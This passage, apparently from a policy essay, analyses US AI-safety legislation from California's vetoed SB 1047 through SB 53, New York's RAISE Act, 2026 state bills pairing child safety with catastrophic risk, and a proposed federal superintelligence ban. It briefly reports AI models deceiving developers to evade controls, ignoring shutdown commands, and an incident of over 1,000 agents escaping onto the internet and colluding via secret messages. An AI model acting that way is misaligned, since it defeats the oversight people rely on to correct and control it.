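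O'Boyle's charge was that the backers' fear was silly, not that they had hidden it. Some opponents did allege a hidden commercial purpose, calling the bill a scheme by the largest AI companies to shut out smaller rivals. That became hard to believe once OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the bill, although Anthropic decided after the amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

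Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren on August 11 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He complained that opponents dismissed supporters as "doomers" preoccupied with the Terminator. Whatever one thought of such existential risks, he wrote, "those risks are not the focus of this legislation". The bill dealt with "very tangible" dangers, such as AI that could help create new pathogens or shut down the electric grid. He described its requirements as modest and noted that it didn't require the government license that Sam Altman had recommended to the Senate.

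This is the closest any backer on record came to denying the aim that critics suspected. Wiener was probably sincere about what he wanted, and the bill's definition of critical harm does list weapons and cyberattacks first. But his account was incomplete. The definition also covered mass casualties caused by a model acting largely on its own, which is fairly close to the films he dismissed. Many supporters who feared extinction judged the bill mainly by how much it would reduce that risk. They said so on public forums, and a co-sponsor's parent organization had published the best-known statement on the subject, so the connection was easy to find. Lofgren could reasonably have felt that Wiener had explained the bill's purpose but not the aims of all its supporters.

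Wiener's reply on present harms was stronger. He explained that Congress often packs many proposals into one large bill, while California's legislature usually takes them one at a time. He listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, on subjects such as deepfake pornography, election ads and biased automated decisions, and added that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were fighting those too. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice agreed that SB 1047 did nothing about immediate harms and called for a "both/and" approach. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi pointed out that his group was also working on deepfake pornography and civil liberties.

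The most candid defense of the bill was *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Legislators who read that could hardly have thought the bill's supporters would be satisfied with it. The four professors included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who had all signed the statement on extinction.

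The coalition also included people with different aims. More than a hundred members of the Hollywood actors' union supported the bill, though some of them doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe and objected instead to AI in general or to companies copying their voices and faces. In a poll that supporters and opponents had worded together, Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25%.

### Two explanations for the failure

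A friend of Soares who helped draft SB 1047 thinks the bill was slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been a little weaker. Soares thinks it failed to get its message across. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that politicians saw it as red tape for an ordinary industry, or an attempt at regulatory capture, rather than as a bill about extinction. He admits that he and his friend both found support in the episode for what they already believed.

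The letters and the veto message don't fit Soares's explanation well. Lofgren and the trade groups that joked about the Terminator understood that the bill was connected to existential risk, and they objected that the danger was speculative. Naming extinction in the bill's first paragraph would have given them more to quote against it, though it might also have forced them to answer the scientists who believed in the danger. Nothing in these documents suggests that they opposed the bill because they had missed its connection to existential risk.

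His explanation accounts better for the fear of capture, which Lofgren and Eshoo raised after the amendments. But even there, they were concerned that few companies would have to comply, and a frank warning about extinction would not have changed that number.

The drafter's explanation also has a problem. The August amendments weakened the bill in the way that was supposed to help, and they won Anthropic's cautious approval. But Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged the changes and still opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. An only slightly weaker bill would have kept the features they disliked most, including liability for developers and a ban on some releases. Newsom eventually signed a much weaker version.

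Many supporters attribute the veto mainly to lobbying rather than to the bill's text or Newsom's veto message. Several wealthy technology investors with ties to Newsom lobbied against the bill, and its backers had few such ties. Because a veto is one person's decision, objections from a few well-connected people could outweigh large majorities in both chambers. Nobody outside the governor's office can say how much the lobbying influenced the decision.

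### What Cruz and Vance were talking about

Soares gives two quotations as evidence that politicians misunderstood. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas said that regulation would "set the U.S. behind China in the race to lead AI innovation". J.D. Vance, now vice president, said it would "entrench the tech incumbents that we actually have" and make things harder for new companies. Soares gives no date or occasion for either remark, and neither politician mentions SB 1047 or California in the quoted words.

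Vance, then a senator from Ohio, seems to have been speaking at a Senate hearing on privacy and AI in July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Assembly. He was criticizing national regulation, and complained that the heads of large technology companies kept coming to Congress to warn of terrible dangers and ask for quick action. He suspected that the result would benefit those companies. Vance had apparently heard that AI was dangerous, but distrusted the warning because of who was giving it. This supports the idea that politicians look for a commercial motive behind AI regulation, but not the idea that they do so because nobody has told them about the danger.

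Cruz's remark is harder to connect to a particular policy. It would fit the Republican attacks on President Biden's October 2023 executive order at least as well as it would fit a state bill. In any case, someone could accept that AI might kill everyone and still worry that China would build it first.

Vance later gave this kind of answer. He had read *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario that includes an ending in which AI systems wipe out humanity. When an interviewer then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Soares was encouraged that Vance took the question seriously. Vance's response does suggest that a plain account of the danger can change what a politician is willing to discuss, although he still worried about competition with China after reading the scenario.

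The quotations show how two national Republicans viewed AI regulation in general, so they are poor evidence of why a Democratic governor vetoed a bill that a Democratic legislature had passed.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him on frontier models. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended making companies disclose more, protecting whistleblowers and setting up a system for reporting incidents. Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, which at first covered whistleblower protections and the computing cluster. He added transparency requirements that summer, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto.

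SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also give state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the public may never see. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

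SB 53 doesn't ban companies from releasing a dangerous model, nor does it require them to undergo audits or be able to shut a model down. If a company decides that a risk is acceptable under its own plan, the state can't use the law to overrule it.

This law is much weaker, but it is the more explicit of the two about losing control of AI. Its definition of catastrophic risk uses the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage found in several US bills, and includes harm caused by a model evading the control of its developer or user. Companies must report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls. The legislature also said openly that advances in AI could pose catastrophic risks and that the act aimed to address them, though it did not mention extinction.

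The same governor who rejected SB 1047 therefore signed SB 53, which described the danger at least as plainly and required much less. This supports the drafter's view that the duties in SB 1047 were the obstacle, but not the view that trimming them slightly would have been enough. It is also evidence against the view of some advocates that a bill has to hide its concern with catastrophe to become law. But other things had changed by 2025. Newsom now had a report from experts he had chosen, models had improved, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before he signed it. Nobody has tried the bill Soares wanted, one built around the threat of extinction, and we can't tell from SB 53 how such a bill would have fared.

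### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a few months before California enacted SB 53. Its sponsors were two Democrats, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. As passed, it resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

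Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's law, removed the ban on dangerous releases, and cut the penalties. But New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and gained a new office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
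|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Every year | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for developers | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, only after harm or imminent risk | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
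| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The penalties in the newer laws are tiny for companies of this size, but their advantage over those in SB 1047 is that the state can fine a company for failing to publish its plan or report an incident even if nobody has been hurt.

Congress could still override both laws. The proposed Great American AI Act would preempt a broad set of state AI laws for three years, and state lawmakers were organizing against it in June 2026.

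### Whether the modest laws helped

SB 53 and the RAISE Act show that a modest law on catastrophic risk can pass even when it names the risk. They give less support to the idea that modest laws grow into stronger ones, because in California the weaker bill followed the defeat of the stronger one. SB 1047 may have helped SB 53 pass. Newsom wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation", and his veto led to the report on which SB 53 relied. This looks more like the door-in-the-face technique, in which a smaller request follows a refused larger one, than the foot-in-the-door technique. In experiments, however, the smaller request had to follow quickly, and here it took a year.

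New York's experience is more worrying for the incremental strategy, because a modest first law became a reason to weaken the next one. When Hochul wanted a weaker bill, California had already enacted one that at least one leading AI company had endorsed, so she could present her changes as sparing companies two sets of rules. She might have demanded changes anyway, given the lobbying against the bill and the Trump administration's hostility to state AI laws. New York's deadline and new office also go a little further than California's law, which is the kind of growth that supporters hope for.

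Legislators in both states voted by wide margins to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous AI models, but each state's governor blocked the ban. Advocates who conclude from SB 1047 that lawmakers will accept only transparency requirements may therefore be generalizing from the decisions of two governors.

In SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation might then be needed. It also told a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. A legislator who voted for SB 53 therefore can't fairly claim that anyone hid the possibility of further legislation. So far, the bills that other states modeled on SB 53 in 2026 have mostly copied its duties without adding a ban on dangerous releases.

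## State bills of 2026 that joined child safety to catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal only with catastrophic risk. In 2026, legislators in four states identified by Pluribus News (Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee and Illinois) proposed bills that built on those laws and added duties to protect children from chatbots. None of the four combined bills became law. The same legislatures passed some of the narrower AI bills they considered that year, which allows a rough comparison between the combined and narrower bills.

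### One plan for two risks

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) would have required companies to write, publish and follow a "public safety and child protection plan", a single document that could cover both subjects. A large frontier developer would have described how it tests whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the results, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. A large chatbot provider would have described how it assesses and reduces the risk that its chatbot harms a minor. Both would have had to use outside assessors and explain how they respond to incidents.

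A company such as OpenAI, which trains frontier models and also runs a popular chatbot, would have had to do all of this. A company that ran a chatbot on someone else's model would have had to write only the part about children, provided it had at least $25 million in annual revenue and a million monthly users. (The committee's summary of the bill gives ten million users, but the bill itself sets the lower figure.)

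Under the bill, a chatbot posed a child safety risk if it might treat a minor in a way that, coming from a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury (including self-harm) or severe emotional distress. For catastrophic risk, the bill used the same threshold of casualties or damage as SB 53. The incident also had to involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

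The two halves shared a regulator, a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and protections for whistleblowers, but little testing. An assessor can check whether a chatbot encourages a depressed teenager to kill himself without finding out whether the underlying model can deceive its developer. The bill is therefore only modest evidence that near-term harms and catastrophic risk should be regulated in the same way, and a legislature could remove either half without rewriting the other.

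Utah's bill separated child safety from catastrophic risk more clearly. The amended text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), called for a public safety plan on catastrophic risk and a separate child protection plan. Both duties applied only to large frontier developers. A company that offered children an AI girlfriend built on another company's model would have had no duties under the bill, which is an odd gap because the bill was meant mainly for children. Tennessee's bill also had separate plans but, according to the summary in LegiList's *HB 1898*, it covered large chatbot providers too.

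Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* went furthest. It used Nebraska's single plan but added yearly outside audits, and it barred large developers from using or releasing a frontier model if that would pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk. The governors of California and New York had both blocked bans of this kind. The bill's section on children was less careful. It gave duties to chatbot companies in general but defined child safety risk only for chatbots that a frontier developer runs on its own model. Read literally, that might have left other chatbot companies with no risk to plan for.

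Published accounts of the penalties differ, partly because the bills set different maximums for different kinds of company. Both versions of Utah's bill cap penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Nebraska and Illinois bills cap them at $1 million per violation for large frontier developers and $50,000 for large chatbot providers.

### How openly the bills named catastrophe

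The text of these bills made clear that they dealt with catastrophic risk. Nebraska's bill was officially called the Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, a name that does not mention children. Its findings said that experts in the AI industry had warned of "grave and catastrophic risks", and only then turned to minors. The Illinois bill's title promised child protection, but its findings listed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and did not mention children. The bill would also have required developers to plan for the danger of using their models to do AI research, which is the first step in the usual account of how superintelligence would arise.

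The bills were also fairly openly a first step. Illinois's bill included a finding that further legislation might be needed if smaller companies' models became dangerous. Utah's bill required a state office to recommend changes to the law every year from 2027.

The Utah, Nebraska and Illinois bills do not mention extinction or superintelligence, so they fall short of the candor Soares asks for. But they were plainly meant, in part, to address the risk of a model evading human control and killing more than 50 people.

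People who followed the bills only through the news could have missed that they also addressed catastrophic risk. In Tennessee, UCBJ's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths* introduced the bill as a way to protect children and families, and the Memphis Flyer also presented it as a child safety measure. According to Citizen Portal's *Tennessee committee advances AI‑safety bill requiring disclosures, AG reporting for major models*, a machine-written summary of the hearing, the House sponsor, Jason Zachary, told the committee that the bill addressed both catastrophic risk from frontier models and the risk chatbots pose to minors. The legislators who voted on the bill therefore heard about the catastrophic risk that the coverage played down.

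### Utah shelves HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, reports that Fiefia told a House committee the bill would not affect AI development. He said it would only require companies to explain how they would keep children and the public safe, and to report incidents. The committee supported the bill unanimously.

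On the House floor, Fiefia said a teenager named Adam had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. "This was preventable," he said, as quoted in UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*. He accused the chatbot's maker of rushing it out to beat a competitor and ignoring the company's own safety protocols.

The story fits HB 286 quite well, though critics of the incremental strategy might see it as a sad case used to promote a bill about something else. The bill would have required a company to publish its safety protocols and let the state fine it for not following them. A company that skips its protocols to beat competitors could endanger a city as well as a child.

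After the debate, House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means putting it on hold. The House never took a final vote.

The White House had already opposed the bill in a one-sentence memo of February 12 to Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, 2026) called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. UPR reported that the House set the bill aside a few days after the memo. But Deseret News reported, shortly after the memo, that House leaders had canceled a floor vote earlier in February because of unresolved questions, so the bill may have been in trouble before the memo.

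The White House still opposed the bill. According to Axios' *Scoop*, its officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia to drop it. An unnamed source told Axios that the officials offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable, and that one of them said nothing Fiefia did could make him happy.

### What Utah's leaders said

Utah's Republican leaders gave two main reasons for holding back. Cullimore, who had sponsored most of the state's earlier AI laws, told Deseret News that those laws regulated what AI products do to consumers, while HB 286 regulated the underlying technology. He thought it was better to protect children by regulating the products they use. Fiefia would have disputed this description of HB 286, since his bill set no rules for how to build a model. Still, a duty to assess a frontier model before release applies earlier in development than a rule about what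 a chatbot may say to a 14-year-old.

The other reason was national security. Senate president Stuart Adams and Mike McKell, the bill's own Senate sponsor, worried that a patchwork of state rules could weaken the country in a global AI race. House speaker Mike Schultz told reporters he could understand the administration's concern about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". This objection applies to the half of HB 286 about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but has little force against a rule on chatbots and suicide.

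The bill probably lost support because leaders could see its provisions on catastrophic risk, not because anyone had hidden them. In the reasons they gave, the leaders did not mention effective altruists, extinction or a concealed agenda. But their statements were diplomatic, and they had worked hard to stay on good terms with the administration, so they may have had reasons they did not give.

Child safety was supposed to make HB 286 hard to reject, but legislators also had an easy alternative that let them reject it and still say they were protecting children. Fiefia's other AI bill, HB 438, dealt only with chatbots. It would have made companion chatbots remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a person, and required crisis resources for users who expressed suicidal thoughts. Schultz said the House would move forward with HB 438 "for sure". McKell said that if the Senate had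 to walk away from HB 286, it would still work on AI and child safety.

Some of the people Fiefia spoke for wanted the larger bill. ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents who lost children to online harms, asked the governor and legislative leaders to revive HB 286, which it called "the bare minimum". Cabrera quotes the group's complaint that officials in Washington had offered no specific objections, legal arguments or amendments. These parents did not seem to feel used by advocates worried about catastrophe.

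Utah voters may not have minded combining child safety with catastrophic risk. Deseret News cites a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, in which more than 70% of Utah voters wanted major financial penalties for AI companies that give terrorists bomb-making instructions, persuade a teenager to commit suicide or interfere with the power grid. The bomb-making and power grid examples resemble the catastrophic-risk half of HB 286.

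HB 438 got much further but narrowly failed in the Senate, so Utah ended the session with neither.

### Nebraska's two votes

Nebraska offers much weaker evidence against combining child safety with catastrophic risk than it first appears to. The legislature passed LB 525, which included rules on chatbots and children, 49 to 0 on April 10, 2026, and postponed LB 1083 indefinitely a week later.

LB 525 was mainly about farm data. According to the Nebraska Legislature's *Ag privacy, AI protections for minors approved*, Senator Mike Jacobson introduced it on the governor's behalf to stop companies from selling farmers' data without their consent. Legislators later added a separate chatbot bill, LB 1185, and nobody seems to have minded that the two subjects had little to do with each other. The unanimous vote on the combined bill was therefore also a vote for a governor's bill in a farming state.

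By the time LB 1083 died, it had nearly stopped being a combined bill. Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) records that the banking committee advanced it 7 to 0, but with an amendment that would have replaced its entire text with another senator's chatbot bill, LB 939. The proposal awaiting floor debate therefore covered only chatbots.

The substitute for LB 1083 would have banned minors from using chatbots with humanlike features, required age verification, and made companies put users' psychological well-being ahead of profit. Users and parents could have sued for up to $10,000 per incident, or for their actual losses if those were greater. LB 1083 gave the public no right to sue. A general objection to strict rules for technology companies therefore doesn't explain why the committee replaced LB 1083. The committee may have cared more about chatbots than about catastrophic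 risk.

Timing also mattered. LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) shows that Senator Tanya Storer, who introduced LB 1083, made it her priority bill on February 19, but the committee did not send it to the floor until March 24. That same day, according to FastDemocracy's *LB 525* (2026), the legislature added the chatbot rules to LB 525. Once those rules were on their way to becoming law, the legislature had less reason to spend floor time on another chatbot bill.

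The indefinite postponement of LB 1083 on April 17 is weak evidence of what senators thought of the bill. FastDemocracy's *LB 1185* (2026) lists the same action on the same day for LB 1185, whose contents the governor had already signed into law as part of LB 525. The legislature seems to have been clearing leftover bills at the end of its session.

Industry support better explains the different results. The same committee heard both bills on February 9, and nobody testified against either. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists Google, the trade group Tech Nebraska and the Greater Omaha Chamber as testifying for LB 1185. The bill barred private lawsuits and protected the original developer of a model from liability for what another company's chatbot did with the model. LB 1083 had support from the attorney general's office, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the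 Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference, but no technology company testified for it.

A chatbot company may have found the text of LB 1083 less threatening in some respects. Its maximum penalty was $50,000 per violation, while LB 1185 allowed up to $500,000 per operator, so a company would have needed more than ten violations to owe more than that under LB 1083. The expensive part of LB 1083 applied to frontier developers, including Google.

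### Tennessee's unanimous House

Tennessee came closest to passing a combined bill. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) reports that Andrew Doris, an analyst at the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that promotes AI safety laws, told the state's AI advisory council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the current text included its feedback. The amendments narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk, exempted chatbots for video games and customer service, and let companies publish summaries of their safety practices instead of full internal documents. StateScoop could not establish which of these changes came from the White House.

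Doris also told the council that the bill fell within the administration's exceptions for state laws on children, because it focused on child safety and transparency and did not dictate how companies build models. Combining child safety with catastrophic risk was supposed to bring this practical advantage. The White House's willingness to comment on Tennessee's bill is some evidence that it worked, though the same exception had not saved Utah's bill.

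On April 15 the Senate sent its version back to committee. The House passed the bill 94 to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026), but the Senate took no further vote on it. BillTrack50 (2026) lists the Senate bill as dead on April 24.

The 94 to 0 House vote shows that a Republican chamber will accept a bill that openly regulates catastrophic risk, at least when the bill also covers child safety. House members may have found it easier to vote yes because the Senate had sidelined the bill the day before. But earlier committee votes of 7 to 0, 20 to 0 and 11 to 0 suggest that the support was real, since the bill's fate was still undecided then.

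The Senate's reasons for balking are less clear. NetChoice (2026), the trade group that had opposed SB 1047, told a Senate committee that the bill's demands were vague and costly, that they raised free-speech problems, and that they would hurt startups and put Tennessee "on a collision course with federal AI policy". Senators may have agreed with some of these objections or run out of time.

Narrower bills did little better in Tennessee. *Research Plan* (2026), by TACIR, a state commission that studies policy for the legislature, reports that legislators turned two of them into requests for a study. One would have made it a felony to knowingly train an AI system to encourage suicide, among other harms. The other would have kept minors away from chatbots that could encourage users to hurt themselves or others. The only measure of this kind to become law that session stops a chatbot from presenting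 itself as a qualified mental health professional. There is therefore no sign in Tennessee that a child-safety bill failed because it also addressed catastrophic risk.

### Illinois drops the children

At a hearing in April, Illinois Senator Mary Edly-Allen offered her colleagues a choice of three bills (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). SB 3261 combined child safety with catastrophic risk, SB 3262 restricted AI features for minors, and SB 3312 dealt only with catastrophic risk. Daniel Didech, another Democrat, sponsored the combined bill in the House as HB 4705.

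The Senate chose a bill that covered only catastrophic risk. In May, after talks that included OpenAI and Anthropic, Edly-Allen backed SB 315, a bill much like SB 3312. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that she explained the change by citing "recommendations and red lines" in the negotiations. The red lines were probably not Anthropic's, since Anthropic also supported the combined House bill. Moore also reports that large companies preferred states to follow the same framework, and neither California nor New York had included chatbots and children in theirs.

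SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. It follows the California and New York laws closely but adds a yearly outside audit. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law takes effect in January 2028.

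HB 4705 never reached a vote. Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* (2026) shows that the bill went back to the Rules Committee in March, but ten more representatives co-sponsored it on a single day in May. The Senate passed a separate bill on companion chatbots, SB 316, which Illinois Senate Democrats' *Ellman advances AI companion safety bill to protect youth and vulnerable users* describes as a response to self-harm and sexually explicit conversations with minors.

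Illinois legislators removed the child-safety provisions and passed the rest of the bill by huge margins, which counts against the idea that catastrophic risk needs to be paired with a more popular issue. Didech said plainly that the law was meant to protect against "the most catastrophic risks" of advanced AI, Capitol News Illinois reported. But Illinois legislators were in a very different position from Utah's Republicans, because Illinois is a Democratic state with a governor willing to defy Trump, and two leading AI companies wanted the bill.

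The negotiations removed the combined bill's ban on using or releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Under SB 315, an auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety plan. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, pointed out that a company could do everything in its plan and still release something risky.

### Comparing bills within each state

| State | Combined bill | Narrower bills |
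|---|---|---|
| Utah | Unanimous in committee, then shelved by the House | Chatbots: passed the House 68–1, failed in the Senate |
| Nebraska | Advanced 7–0 with its text replaced, then postponed | Chatbots: became law as part of a farm-data bill, 49–0 |
| Tennessee | Passed the House 94–0, stalled in the Senate | Chatbots: two bills became studies; a rule on mental health claims became law |
| Illinois | No floor vote | Catastrophic risk: became law. Chatbots: passed the Senate |

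None of the combined bills became law, but at least three narrower ones did. Comparing bills within a state holds the legislators and the year constant, but the bills still differed in their sponsors, supporters, costs and places on the legislative calendar.

Four failures are also too few to prove much. Most state bills have less than a one in four chance of becoming law, and even with a one in four chance each, the four combined bills would all fail about 32% of the time (0.75⁴).

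Federal opposition is the most obvious other cause. It clearly hurt the Utah bill and may have hurt Tennessee's, and it was stronger against bills that regulated frontier developers. A combined bill with a Republican sponsor had to pass despite the president's displeasure, while a bill about chatbots alone could more easily qualify for his exception for children. The burden on developers also mattered. Utah's Libertas Institute, a libertarian group, told Deseret News that HB 286 went beyond the California and New York laws and would be very difficult to comply with. Nebraska's bill had already lost most of its purpose when it died at the end of the session.

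Combining subjects also has a drawback unrelated to secrecy. A combined bill attracts supporters of both halves, but it gives legislators who object to either half a reason to vote no. Suppose 60 of 100 members like the child-safety half, 55 like the catastrophic-risk half, and 40 like both. If members vote for the combined bill when they like either half, it gets 75 votes. If they vote for it only when they like both, it gets 40 and fails, although each half could have passed alone. The unanimous committee votes suggest that most members did not insist on liking both halves. But party leaders and committee chairs control which bills reach the floor, and one leader who objects to half of a bill can stop all of it.

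### The charge against Encode AI and the Secure AI Project

Opponents accuse two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, of using child safety to bring AI regulation into Republican states. Encode AI, a youth group, co-sponsored SB 1047 under its earlier name, Encode Justice. The Dossier made a version of this charge when it attacked the Utah bill and called child safety "window dressing".

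The criticism is partly plausible. Child safety clearly helped bring in conservative allies. The Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference both testified for LB 1083 and for LB 939, which covered only chatbots. They seem unlikely to have testified for a bill about stolen model weights.

The public record also suggests that the Secure AI Project cares most about catastrophic risk. Doris testified for LB 1083 in Nebraska, but the group is not among the listed witnesses for LB 939 or LB 1185. In Illinois it helped shape SB 315 after the provisions on children had been removed. This suggests that the group would have dropped the provisions on catastrophic risk less readily than Utah's leaders did. It doesn't show that the group's interest in children was a pretext, since a small organization can't testify on everything and the Illinois Senate was dealing with chatbots in another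 bill.

But having a main interest does not mean hiding it. At the Illinois hearing in April, Wisor raised both concerns within a minute. He told senators about seven families who had sued AI companies after losing children to suicide. He then said that at least three leading companies had disclosed that their models might help novices build biological weapons, and mentioned recent cyberattacks that used AI. When Pritzker signed SB 315, Wisor openly treated the law as a first step, calling it "a huge step forward" and saying he wanted outside experts to judge when models were ready for release.

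Doris's argument in Tennessee comes closer to what critics complain about, because he stressed child safety and transparency to argue that a bill about catastrophic risk fell within a federal exception. However, he made the argument in a presentation to a state council, and the White House had already read the bill. His advocacy was perhaps a little generous to the bill, but the text was clear about what it covered.

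### Who pays is a separate question

The complaint that groups don't disclose their funders is separate from the complaint that they hide their aims, since a group can do either without the other. Nebraska's committee statement lists the organization each witness represented but not that organization's donors. US law generally allows nonprofits to keep their donors' names from the public. Industry groups that oppose AI bills can do this as well as groups that support them, so a lack of public information about donors is weak evidence of a hidden aim.

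Funding can still matter to a legislator. If three groups testify for a bill and one foundation pays for all three, their agreement means less than it seems to. Someone who learns about the shared funding only afterward may feel misled, even if all the testimony was true.

OpenAI has also questioned Encode's funding. In 2025, during a legal fight with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed Encode for information about any links to him. Encode said Musk had nothing to do with the group and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate critics.

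### OpenAI's ballot measure

EPIC and its allies have accused OpenAI itself of using child safety as cover. The company drafted a California ballot measure on children and AI, then merged it in January 2026 with a rival proposal from Common Sense Media.

Such a measure could plausibly protect OpenAI, because California's legislature can't change a law that voters have passed by ballot measure unless voters approve the change or the measure itself allows it. A company that helps write such a law can therefore limit how legislators later change the rules. Common Sense Media's involvement is some evidence that the measure also offered children real protection, and a company can want to protect children as well as itself.

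An Illinois bill, SB 3444, gives more direct evidence of what OpenAI wanted from AI laws. The bill, which Cutinello describes as an initiative of the company, would have protected a frontier developer from liability for critical harms caused by its model if the developer had adopted and published safety requirements based on EU rules or on an agreement with a federal agency, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI pursued that protection openly, in a bill whose main provisions didn't mention children. A month later it supported SB 315, which imposed new duties without offering that protection in return, so escaping liability was not its only interest.

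The California campaign was less open about its funding, and some coalition members did not know about OpenAI's money. They may have agreed with everything the coalition proposed, but at least one was bothered to learn late who was behind it. Advocates worried about extinction would risk the same reaction if they recruited parents' groups without telling them why.

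## National bills that name catastrophic risk openly, and scrutiny of who backs them

An advocate who fears that allies will feel deceived could state the aim from the start. Several members of Congress did this in 2026 with bills about AI that escapes human control or kills large numbers of people, without pairing the subject with children and chatbots. None of these bills had become law by early December. Any that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

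### A ban on superintelligence

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would watch frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands, and supervise their removal. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that was built. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which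 MeriTalk explains as forced, permanent closure. The United States would seek international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". The second covers systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is much wider than the usual meaning of superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. Leading models already match skilled people at many tasks, so a court might find that the ban covers products on sale today. A legislator who shares Sanders's fear could still vote against the bill because its definition is so broad.

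The sponsors describe the danger bluntly. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Sanders warning of "potentially cataclysmic results" and saying that a few "Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future. The announcement mentions bioweapons that might kill tens of millions of people, though it does not use the word "extinction". It also describes an incident that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, in which more than 1,000 of the company's AI agents found a way onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around its restrictions.

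Sanders and Casar also quote the companies' promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its models outgrew its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta later made similar commitments. The sponsors present the bill as a way to hold the companies to these promises, so they can ask for a drastic measure while pointing out that the industry once agreed to a version of it.

When the bill's two sponsors unveiled it on September 23, some people inside the industry went further than they did. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thought "an existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely result of the present course. A safety researcher at OpenAI also endorsed the bill. Both were supporting a pause in their own employers' work, so the usual suspicion that AI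 companies talk up the danger to sell products doesn't fit them well.

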